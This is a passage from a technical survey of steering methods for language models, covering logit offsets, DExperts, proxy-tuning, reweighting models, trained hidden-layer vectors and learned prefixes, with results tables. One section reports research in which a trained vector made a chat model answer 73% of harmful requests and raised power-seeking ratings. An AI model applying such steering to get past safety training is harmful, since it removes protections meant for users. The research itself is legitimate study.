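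The limit on *ε* is very strict because the distance is measured over the whole vocabulary in the worst context. If one token in one context needs an offset that differs by 0.02 from the one it gets, a 2% change in its odds, the guarantee no longer holds. No realistic task will meet this limit. The bound shows why long answers and varied contexts are difficult for a fixed offset, but it can't be used to predict how much a real model will improve. It also doesn't cover the accuracy experiments, because their reward of −∞ has no finite range.

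### Results on reasoning tasks

The accuracy experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the fixed offset raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.1%. The 95% intervals (about 1.3 points either way) do not overlap, so the gain is probably real. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the unsteered model scored 33.9% and the gain was smaller.

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, correct answers rose from 10 to 13 out of 45. This is a larger increase in percentage points (from 22.2% to 28.9%), but the confidence intervals extend 13 points in each direction, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. LoRA trained by reinforcement learning got 14 right.

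As a control, Cohen and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 32 groups and learned one offset per group. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered model, so the useful information seems to be in the offsets for individual tokens.

They also trained offsets to shorten answers. The table gives the mean length on MATH in tokens.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed offset | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
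| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The two methods had slightly different goals. LoRA training rewarded short answers only when they were correct. The fixed offset was trained on length alone, and the researchers then chose settings that preserved accuracy on held-out problems. Even so, the gap between their results is large. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so Qwen3-4B must have reached the limit almost every time, and the fixed offset did not change that.

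### Which tokens the vector favours

Cohen and colleagues generated new answers with the accuracy vector and measured how much it changed the probability of each token that appeared. Of 5,739 such tokens, 137 became more likely on average and 5,602 less likely.

The vector most strongly promotes the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem". The software treats "Problem" as a signal to stop, because it usually means the model has finished its answer and is about to generate another exercise. The vector also promotes words such as "Since" and "Answer", and the digits 1, 2 and 3. Some promoted tokens, such as "Keywords" and "America", are probably leftovers from web pages about mathematics.

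The suppressed tokens include "Question", "Examples", "Explanation" and "Lesson", connecting words such as "Moreover", and first names such as "Alice". The vector barely lowers their logits, since its most negative entry is only −0.00025. They lose probability because the vector promotes other tokens that compete with them at the same positions. A word like "Lesson" loses probability to the end-of-text marker mainly when the model could stop.

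This suggests that part of the accuracy gain comes from ending answers cleanly. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find a final result, so a model can score higher by stopping in time without getting better at mathematics.

The ideal correction would change with the context, favouring 56 after "7 × 8 =" and 54 after "6 × 9 =", because those tokens lead to correct answers. A fixed vector has to favour the same number in both places. Similarly, the vector trained for short answers suppresses "Check", which often begins a verification step, whether or not the calculation needs checking.

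### Offsets from a second model

To make the offset depend on the context, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two additional language models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the desired quality and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite quality. At each step all three models read the same text, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models becomes the offset:

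$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-}), \qquad P' \propto P \left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *z*, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and *α* now sets the strength of the offset. Before adding the offset, Liu and colleagues remove the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the base model, so that the offset can't make them likely again.

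For detoxification, they trained the expert on 1.4 million harmless online comments and the anti-expert on 160,000 toxic ones. They steered GPT-2 at strength 2 and tested it with the same kind of prompts and measures later used to test LM-Steer.

| Method | Average of the highest toxicity per prompt | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| Text written by the expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 |
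| DExperts with large expert models | 0.314 | 0.128 |
| DExperts with small expert models | 0.302 | 0.118 |

The expert alone barely helped. Both the expert and the anti-expert had learned to write like online comments, and toxicity is only one aspect of that style. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits cancels much of what the two have in common and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. Small experts worked as well as large ones, though their output was somewhat less fluent. Even with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU, DExperts roughly matched the best earlier method.

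The fixed offset that Han and colleagues later trained did slightly better on the first measure and slightly worse on the second, so a context-dependent offset was not clearly better on this task. The context-dependent offset had a greater advantage for sentiment, where the right words depend more on the prompt.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the formula to a broader goal, making a large model behave as if someone had fine-tuned it. The expert is a small tuned model and the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning. With the strength fixed at 1, the formula becomes

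$$z' = z_{\text{large}} + \left(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\right)$$

If tuning has brought the small model to the optimum of the reward objective above, the difference in brackets equals the ideal correction for that model, log *Z(s, t)*, up to a constant. Proxy-tuning uses this difference as an estimate of the large model's correction. But the estimate reflects how likely the small model is to finish well after a given token, so it may undervalue a step that only the large model could continue successfully from.

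Liu and colleagues steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model using tuned and untuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The tuned version is Llama-2's chat model for the first three tests in the table and a model trained on code for the two programming tests. All figures are percentages. The programming scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts is correct.

| Test | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B |
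|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions: win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA: informative and true | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Writing Python functions | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Python data-science problems | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and the tuned 70B model across the chat tests, but results varied widely by test. It closed only about half of the gap on GSM8K, while on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, it did better than direct tuning.

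The results are weakest for programming, where the combination of three models did about as well as the small tuned model alone, which takes far less compute to run. Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. If general pretraining at a larger scale adds little to a model that already specialises in code, adding that difference cannot improve the small tuned model.

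Proxy-tuning can produce changes that a fixed offset cannot. When Liu and colleagues steered a large model with a small one fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions, at least 99.7% of the large model's answers followed the training format, which puts the final result after four hash marks. The untuned model would rarely use this format, and a fixed offset that favored the marks would do so throughout the answer, when they should appear only at the end.

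When the chat model steered Llama-2-13B on word problems, the probability of the chosen token rose by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations and 0.056 on the right-hand side. So the offset contributed more to setting up a calculation than to working out its result.

### A reweighting model trained for the task

In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) train the offset together with the model it will steer, which neither DExperts nor proxy-tuning does. They use a small network they call a reweighting model, which they derive from a method for training classifiers on mislabeled data.

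One approach assumes that the texts for the new task contain the true next tokens, and that the closed model learned from a corrupted version of them in which, at each step, a true token *i* turned into token *j* with probability $T_{ij}$. If *b* is the vector of true next-token probabilities, the closed model has learned to predict $T^\top b$, and someone who knew *T* could correct for the corruption.

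With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, *T* has 10 billion entries, and it may differ from one context to the next. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore assume that *T* is diagonal, which leaves one number per token, and let the reweighting model compute these numbers from the text so far. Its output *r* multiplies the closed model's probabilities:

$$P'(t \mid s) = \frac{P_0(t \mid s)\; r(t \mid s)}{\sum_u P_0(u \mid s)\; r(u \mid s)}$$

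The logit offset is log *r(t | s)*. Training adjusts the reweighting model until the product gives the task texts a high probability. This requires the closed model's probabilities for those texts but not its gradients.

The derivation has a gap at the step that makes *T* diagonal. Each row of *T* contains the probabilities of everything a token can turn into, so it must sum to 1. A diagonal *T* must therefore have only ones on its diagonal, which describes data with no corruption. The idea of noisy labels is better understood as motivation, because the method does not depend on it. A sufficiently flexible *r* could turn the model's distribution into any other by supplying the ratio between the two.

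Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on four writing tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, the reweighting model had a single layer with hidden states of 256 numbers. The table shows BLEU scores against reference texts.

| Method | Restaurant descriptions | Sentences from facts | Sentences from given words | Adidas product texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.3 | 14.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
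| Prompt with three examples | 35.3 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Small model alone | 24.5 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama with reweighting | 36.9 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama with LoRA | 37.0 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 7.2 |

Reweighting came close to LoRA on the first three tasks. On the product texts, the differences between the trained methods were smaller than the variation between training runs. In tests on GPT-2, deeper reweighting models overfit because there were at most a few thousand training texts. Starting from a small pretrained model helped.

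Three people compared 100 reweighted product texts with texts generated from a prompt with three examples, and on average they judged the reweighted text closer to the original in 81% of cases. Reweighted text can still be inaccurate. For a T-shirt listed as grey, with no material given, the reweighted model described a white shirt "made with recycled materials". "Recycled" is one of the most frequent words in the training texts. Without reweighting, Llama also called the shirt white but did not mention recycling.

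### What the interfaces allow

The methods need different kinds of access to the large model.

| Method | During training | For each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | Sampled answers and the probability of each sampled token | A logit-bias setting |
| DExperts and proxy-tuning | Nothing | Probabilities for all candidate tokens, and a way to continue from the chosen one |
| Reweighting model | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position of the training texts | The same as DExperts |

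The second model must also use the same vocabulary as the large one, or a developer has to translate between the two.

The context-dependent methods still work when an interface returns probabilities for only some tokens, but they can adjust only those tokens. In 2021, OpenAI's interface returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Using these, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model offered, from 0.515 to 0.111.

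When Liu and colleagues ran their proxy-tuning experiments, the interface for GPT-3.5 returned only five candidate tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. On questions about recent news, accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert was trained on articles retrieved for the same questions.

OpenAI still gives limited access to its models' token probabilities. The code file *openai responses options*, from a developer library, limits requests to 20 alternative tokens per position. Reasoning models may return none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gives the expected error message for GPT-5 models as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's reference page, which now uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, links to a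 separate guide for settings that reasoning models don't support.

Without token probabilities, Cohen and colleagues' estimator cannot work, even if the interface accepts logit biases, because it divides by those probabilities.

Other providers differ in what they support. Weights & Biases, which sells machine-learning tools, documents an interface with fields for logit biases, token probabilities and the most likely alternative tokens. Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected a request for token probabilities from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

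Cohen et al. and Hiranandani et al. tested models with public weights but treated them as closed. Such models are also, for now, the most reliable source of complete logits. But anyone who runs one on their own hardware can usually compute gradients too, and so can train a vector inside the network.

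## How is a vector for a hidden layer trained?

With access to a model's weights, a developer can compute gradients and train a vector for any layer. Nearly all methods follow the same procedure:

1. Choose the layers and token positions at which to add the vector *v*. Set *v* to zero or to small random numbers.
2. Run the frozen model on a batch of training texts up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace the hidden state $h_t$ at each chosen position with $h_t + v$.
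4. Run the remaining layers and compute a loss *L* from the output probabilities.
5. Work backwards through those layers to find the gradient of *L* with respect to *v*, and move *v* a small step against it. Leave the weights unchanged.
6. Repeat with new texts until the loss on held-out texts stops falling.

If *v* starts at zero, training begins from the exact behaviour of the original model. When the same vector enters at several positions, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions:

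$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

If moving $h_3$ in one direction would lower the loss, but $h_7$ would have to move in the opposite direction, the two contributions cancel.

Researchers choose different layers for the vector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, add one vector at layer 15 of a 32-layer Llama 2 model. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) uses a separate constant vector at each of layers 5 to 20, trained with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, which are much higher than in its other set-ups.

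### Why a constant vector can have a changing effect

The layers above a vector process it together with the text, so its effect on the logits need not be a fixed offset.

Take again the two-token language in which B should follow A, and A should follow B, 90% of the time. Let the hidden state have two coordinates, *s* and *g*. The value of *s* is 1 after A and −1 after B, and *g* is always 0. The next layer contains two neurons with the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

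$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(s + g - 1), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(-s + g - 1)$$

B's logit is $2.2\,(n_1 - n_2)$, and A's is zero. Adding the constant vector *v* = (0, 1) changes *g* from 0 to 1.

| Previous token | $n_1, n_2$ unsteered | Probability of B | $n_1, n_2$ steered | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 50% | 1, 0 | 90% |
| B | 0, 0 | 50% | 0, 1 | 10% |

In this example, one constant vector added to the hidden layer makes a change that no fixed logit offset can make. The vector turns on a rule that the weights already contain. It could not create the neurons that implement this rule if the layer lacked them.

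Attention can also make the effect depend on the text. Suppose *v* enters at every position, and leave aside normalisation and position encoding. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* becomes

$$(q_i + W_Q v)\cdot(k_j + W_K v)$$

After multiplying out, the terms without $k_j$ are the same for every *j*, so the softmax cancels them. The part that still matters is

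$$q_i \cdot k_j + (W_Q v)\cdot k_j$$

Tokens whose keys match $W_Q v$ therefore receive more attention, and the text determines which tokens those are.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) examines how trained vectors affect the output. The researchers passed a vector through the value and output matrices of the attention heads and injected the sum of the results into the residual stream. This restored much of the vector's benefit, so a large part of the effect passes through the attention heads. The experiment does not measure how much the effect varies from one text to another.

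### The likelihood of a target text

The simplest loss is the negative log-probability of the text *y* that the steered model should produce after a prompt *x*:

$$L(v) = -\sum_k \log P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k};\, v)$$

*COLD-Steer* (2026) writes this objective in a general form that covers both constant vectors and ReFT. The drawbacks it lists are that training needs many labelled examples and requires both tuning and several passes over the data.

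This loss comes from the experiments on reproducing single sentences. For that purpose, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) strictly defines *v* as a steering vector for a sentence only if the model generates exactly that sentence when it always picks the most likely token. Most developers now want a vector that raises the probability of many texts with a common property. Training with this loss reinforces everything those texts have in common, including their format and length, so it isolates one property only if the training data does.

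### Offsets at the start of a text

Qiao (2026), in *A Better Start for Language Models*, uses the likelihood loss to adapt a model to a type of text, such as Wikipedia articles or code. Models predict the first tokens of a text worst, because they have almost no context. Qiao adds a trained vector to the embeddings at only the first *K* positions:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \delta_t \quad \text{for } t \le K$$

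Training adds a small penalty on the size of *δ* and takes under three minutes on a few hundred documents. On Wikipedia, five offsets reduced perplexity by 28% for Llama-3.1-8B (from 13.6 to 9.8) and by 23% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

In a separate comparison, Qiao tuned LoRA's learning rate and stopped training early to avoid overfitting. The table shows the change in perplexity on Wikipedia. Mamba is a recurrent model, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention.

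| Method | Trained numbers for Llama | Mamba-2.8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset at the first position | 4,096 | −21.6% | −21.0% |
| Offsets at the first five positions | 20,480 | −22.2% | −15.7% |
| Soft prompt of five vectors | 20,480 | −14.7% | −15.1% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 426,000 | −31.7% | −25.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 6.8 million | −31.5% | −27.9% |

Five offsets can do everything that one can, since training could leave the other four at zero. Their worse result on Llama is therefore a failure of training. In another test with 500 training documents, five offsets did slightly better than one.

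Qiao also trained logit offsets for the same first positions. They reduced perplexity by at most 7.9% on Llama and 0.6% on Mamba, and they did not change the loss after the fifth position. A single embedding offset reduced perplexity after that position by 14% on Llama and 21% on Mamba, because its effect carries through the model to later predictions. The logit offsets could not have this effect, since a bias at position 3 cannot change token scores at position 50. The test did not include a logit offset applied throughout the text.

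The large gains are specific to Wikipedia. On Mamba-2.8B, the matching offset reduced perplexity by 26% for Wikipedia but by only 3.3% for web text, 1.9% for books and 1.6% for code. Qiao attributes the difference to Wikipedia's specialised vocabulary. The formatting of the Wikipedia collection, WikiText-103, may also contribute, since hyphens inside words appear as "@-@", which a model would otherwise assign a low probability. Using the Wikipedia offset on code raised perplexity by 14%.

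The offset improved tasks that depend on the first few tokens. Mamba's accuracy at picking the true continuation of a Wikipedia text from several candidates rose from 70% to 79%. Accuracy on standard tests with worked examples in the prompt did not change measurably.

During text generation, software that reuses cached keys and values processes one new token at a time, so a careless implementation treats every new token as the first and adds the offset each time. In Qiao's tests, this made the output highly repetitive. Adding the offset only at the true first positions avoided the problem.

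### Preference between two answers

Cao and colleagues train on pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the target behaviour ($y^+$) and one that shows the opposite ($y^-$). They adapt the loss of direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method:

$$L(v) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_v(y^+ \mid x)}{P_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_v(y^- \mid x)}{P_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

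$P_v$ is the steered model, $P_0$ is the original, and *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how far the steered model moves from the original. The loss falls as the target answer gains probability relative to its opposite. Because it depends only on this relative gain, the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the opposite's probability falls further.

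In bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), each training step also randomly sets a sign *d* to +1 or −1. It adds *dv* instead of *v* and multiplies both terms inside *σ* by *d*. When *d* is −1, the loss favours the opposite answer, so training also optimises −*v*. Users can then choose the direction and strength of steering.

Cao and colleagues developed BiPO because extracted vectors often failed. The usual extraction method compares the model's hidden states after answer "A" to a multiple-choice question with those after answer "B". In one example, "A" meant secretly keeping a gold deposit. The researchers inserted "A" as the model's answer and added the extracted wealth-seeking vector, but the model then advised against keeping the gold. The hidden state at "A" evidently did not represent an intention to act on that answer.

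The trained vectors had larger effects on Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 judged that, without steering, the model gave helpful answers to none of a set of harmful requests. With the trained vector it answered 73%, while two kinds of extracted vector left the rate at 0%. Subtracting the trained vector reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass the model's safety training, from 16% to 0%.

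GPT-4 also rated answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed certain behaviours. Cao and colleagues tested each vector alone and together with another.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Its own vector | Both vectors | Other vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 | Seeking wealth |
| Seeking wealth | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 | Seeking power |
| Accepting less helpful, honest and harmless goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 | Hallucination |
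| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 | Accepting such goals |

Cao and colleagues present this as evidence that vectors work well together. It also shows that the vectors are not independent, because adding a vector for one behaviour strengthened another behaviour. A link between power and wealth is unsurprising, but a link between hallucination and a change of goals is less expected.

With steering at normal strength, the model scored between 45.4% and 46.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 45.9% unsteered. The 1,710 questions are enough to rule out a large loss of knowledge but not a small one. Cao and colleagues did not run the test at double strength, which they used for their clearest examples of changed behaviour.

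The advantage did not last on stronger models. A post co-written by Mark Kurzeja on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes vectors trained for Google's Gemini 1.5 with a method called BiDPO. On the first version of the model, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and mostly preserved other abilities. Prompts worked much better on the second version, and the vectors no longer beat them, so the team ended the project.

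### Imitating a prompt with examples

A vector can also replace the worked examples in a prompt. The developer runs the frozen model twice on each query, once with examples *D* and once with only the vector, and trains the vector to make the output distributions match:

$$L(v) = \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid D, x)\;\|\;P(\cdot \mid x;\, v)\big)$$

The reason this might work lies in the attention formula. For a token in the query, the output of an attention head is

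$$\mu\, a_D + (1-\mu)\, a_x = a_x + \mu\,(a_D - a_x)$$

where $a_D$ is the head's average over the examples, $a_x$ its average over the query, and *μ* the share of attention that goes to the examples. The examples therefore shift the output by $\mu(a_D - a_x)$. This shift is different for each query token, and a constant vector can copy only what the shifts have in common.

In *LIVE*, Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) applied this to questions about images, using the 9-billion-parameter model IDEFICS. They trained one vector and one strength for each layer, 131,104 numbers in total, on 8,000 question–answer pairs. They gave each training query a different random set of 32 examples so that the vectors would capture the task rather than the details of particular examples. They combined the imitation loss with the likelihood of the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions,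 one of which, OK-VQA, requires outside knowledge.

| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| 32 examples in the prompt | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| Best extracted vector | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| LIVE, imitation loss only | 54.8% | 46.9% |
| LIVE, answer loss only | 41.6% | 44.0% |
| LIVE, both losses | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| LoRA on the output layer | 49.0% | 34.2% |

Training LIVE only to imitate the prompt brought it within two points of the prompt's score, and also training it on the correct answers raised it above that score. The extracted vector captured a cruder pattern. In 111 cases it led the model to answer "yes" or "no" to a question that called for another kind of answer, compared with three cases for LIVE.

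The comparison with LoRA is weak evidence for LIVE. To keep the number of trained parameters low, Peng and colleagues applied LoRA only to the layer that produces the logits, where it could not change how the model processed the image or the question.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* trains its vectors to imitate a version of the model that has undergone reinforcement learning, instead of using a prompt as the teacher.

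In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) extract vectors from examples and use gradients only to set four mixing strengths per layer, or 128 numbers for Llama-2-7B. Across nine text-classification tasks, this raised average accuracy from 58.1% without examples to 75.1%, close to the 76.4% reached with examples in the prompt. On these tasks, extracted vectors seem to need little training beyond setting their strengths.

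### Two vectors in place of examples

STAVE, the method in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026), also needs no examples when the model answers a query. It adds two vectors to the input embeddings and trains them on correct answers with the likelihood loss instead of by imitation. Each training query appears once with examples in the prompt and once without.

The readout vector enters at the last token of the prompt and at the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The other vector enters at most of the remaining tokens, including the question and the image. Ding and colleagues call it a context vector, but it is unrelated to the final hidden state of that name, so "prompt vector" is clearer here. If a vector *w* enters at *N* tokens, each of them receives

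$$\tilde e_t = e_t + \frac{w}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The square root keeps the total size of the change the same for short and long prompts. Using one vector for all tokens works badly because it spreads this change evenly, regardless of each token's gradient. In a test with the model Idefics2, the last token and the answer words accounted for 76% of the gradient but would have received under 2% of a shared update. Image tokens, which had almost no gradient, would have received most of it.

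Ding and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples for each multimodal task. The table gives accuracy for the question sets and a similarity score, which can exceed 100, for captions of COCO photographs. The row for examples shows the best result from using 8, 16 or 32 examples.

| Method | LLaVA: VQAv2 | LLaVA: OK-VQA | LLaVA: captions | Idefics2: VQAv2 | Idefics2: OK-VQA | Idefics2: captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
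| No examples | 27.7 | 12.9 | 107.3 | 47.6 | 29.5 | 80.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | 68.6 | 48.4 | 124.6 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 129.5 |
| LoRA | 74.7 | 53.1 | 129.4 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 132.8 |
| LIVE | 75.2 | 53.7 | 129.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 128.2 |
| STAVE | 76.1 | 55.8 | 130.5 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 134.2 |

STAVE trained about 8,000 numbers, while LoRA trained between 17 and 20 million. This version of LoRA was a stronger baseline than the one in Peng and colleagues' study and performed about as well as LIVE. The trained methods' lead over in-context learning may be slightly overstated, because Ding and colleagues report scores from the best training epoch on the validation data.

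They also tested five language models from 2021 to 2023 on 18 short text tasks, such as translating words. Average accuracy was 12.5% without examples, 90.8% with 15 examples in the prompt, 77.7% with LoRA and 91.5% with STAVE. STAVE therefore did only slightly better than a good prompt. LoRA scored lower than a prompt with five examples, possibly because it was poorly tuned. Each task had at most 256 training queries, and Qiao warns that untuned LoRA easily overfits a few hundred documents.

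Much of the gain comes from getting the model to output an answer that it already ranks above the other possible answers. Without steering, the correct first token often ranked highest among the possible answers on VQAv2, but the model almost never produced it because other tokens, such as parts of the prompt template, ranked higher still. The readout vector alone was enough to make the model answer. The prompt vector alone improved the ranking of the correct answer but rarely changed the output.

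The prompt vector's effect also depended more on the query than the readout vector's did. At the last token, the readout vector caused mostly the same change in every prompt. The change from the prompt vector became specific to each prompt from the middle layers on. This is direct evidence that a constant vector can have an effect that depends on context.

In all four of Ding and colleagues' tests, adding the vectors at the input embeddings worked best or tied for best. The benefit shrank when they added the vectors at later layers. A vector added to the prompt after the last layer can influence only the first token of the answer. In Subramani and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, however, a vector at the embedding reproduced sentences far less well than one in the middle layers. The difference may come from the tasks, since Subramani and colleagues' vector had to specify a whole sentence, while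 STAVE's vectors have to bring out an ability the model already has. The best layer therefore probably depends on the task.

The results also suggest that a vector doesn't always have to be trained to imitate a teacher. LIVE did poorly when Peng and colleagues trained it on answers alone, but STAVE needs no teacher. Removing the examples from STAVE's training prompts lowered Idefics2's accuracy on VQAv2 by only 0.1 points. Training with examples mattered more when a later prompt included an example. In that case, accuracy on the text tasks was 92.2% after training with examples and 88.9% after training without them.

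### A network that produces the vector

Each new behaviour normally needs its own training run. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network that takes a description of a behaviour, such as "use C++ syntax", and outputs a vector for that behaviour. This network starts as a copy of the model it steers, with some of the later layers removed. During training, the steered model runs with the generated vector, and the gradients of the likelihood loss on a suitable answer pass back through the vector into the second network.

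Sun and colleagues used about 16,000 descriptions from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and added the vectors at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for following the user's request, following the description and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. "New" descriptions did not appear in training.

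| Method | 2B, trained descriptions | 2B, new descriptions | 9B, trained descriptions | 9B, new descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each description | 0.51 | – | 0.63 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| HyperSteer, also reads the user's prompt | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| HyperSteer, also reads the model's hidden states | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
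| Written instruction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

On the 9B model, a vector generated from a new description did as well as one trained separately for its description. The score on new descriptions rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training descriptions.

The best version calculates a different vector for every user prompt, so its results are weak evidence of what a constant vector can do. It performed as well as written instructions on the descriptions used in training, but worse on new ones. FLAS, a 2026 successor, departs further from using a single vector. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), its network learns a velocity for each point in the space of hidden states, conditioned on the description.

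### Training on a single example

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, tested how far a vector generalises when the training data is one example. They worked with LLaVA-v1.5, a model that describes images and sometimes mentions objects that are not there. For one image they took a good and a bad caption, both written by the model. The bad one added an ostrich to a scene with giraffes. The training loss has a term that raises the probability of the good caption and one that lowers the probability of the bad caption:

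$$L_+ = -\sum_k \log P(y^+_k), \qquad L_- = -\sum_k \log\big(1 - P(y^-_k)\big)$$

Here each probability is conditional on the image, the prompt, the earlier tokens and *v*. Another term keeps *v* close to an untrained "anchor". The method calculates this anchor by having an image generator redraw the image from the model's own caption, then comparing the embeddings of the two images.

Shi and colleagues chose the example by sampling several captions for each of many images and picking the image whose captions varied most in quality. They then added the trained vector at the image tokens for all other images.

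| Method | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those named | Real objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Untrained anchor, new for each image | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% |
| Vector trained on one example | 28.8% | 7.7% | 77.3% |
| Fine-tuning on AI feedback (RLAIF-V) | 18.1% | 4.7% | 59.2% |

The vector nearly halved the number of captions that named absent objects and caused few real objects to be left out. The choice of example affected the loss of real objects more than the reduction in false ones. With ten randomly chosen examples, an average of 24.6% of captions named an absent object, but the captions named only 67.4% of the real objects. A poorly chosen example seems to make the model less likely to name any object, real or absent.

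The same approach also raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, by 3 to 6 points on three sets of images. Weak steering reduced false objects at every layer, but strong steering reduced them mainly at layers 1 to 5 and increased them at layers 10 to 22.

For a second task, recognising abusive memes, Shi and colleagues trained a new vector on another single example. Average accuracy rose from 46.3% to 55.7%, with gains of 24 points for harmful content but only 0.3 for sarcasm.

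## What can a learned prefix do that an added vector cannot, and where does it stop?

Soft prompts and learned prefixes influence the real tokens only through attention, so their effect depends on which token is attending.

### Soft prompts and learned prefixes

The frozen network computes a soft prompt's keys and values at every layer, whereas a learned prefix's keys and values are trained directly. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has about 82,000 trained numbers, and a prefix of the same length has 5.2 million.

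Ordinary text placed before the input also leaves keys and values in the attention cache. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats worked examples as an untrained prefix, and a soft prompt as a prefix limited to keys and values that the frozen network can compute from some input. A learned prefix has no such limit, so it can do everything a soft prompt of the same length can do. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that in the first layer, a soft prompt acts exactly as a one-layer prefix.

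A prefix's extra freedom does not always help. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) compared prefixes with added vectors as ways to store what a model learns from experience, and prefixes did worse overall despite having more trained parameters.

### A prefix as a vector that changes with the context

Take one attention head and one token with query *q*. Without a prefix, the head's output *o* is a weighted average of the text's values. Let $Z_x$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the text's keys, and $Z_P$ the same sum for the prefix's keys:

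$$Z_x = \sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad Z_P = \sum_i e^{q\cdot k^P_i/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

With the prefix, the softmax divides by $Z_x + Z_P$ instead of $Z_x$. Grouping the text's terms and the prefix's terms gives

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,p = o + \lambda\,(p - o), \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_x}$$

where *p* is the average of the prefix's values, weighted by how well their keys match *q*. This is the formula given earlier for worked examples in a prompt, except that training now chooses the keys and values.

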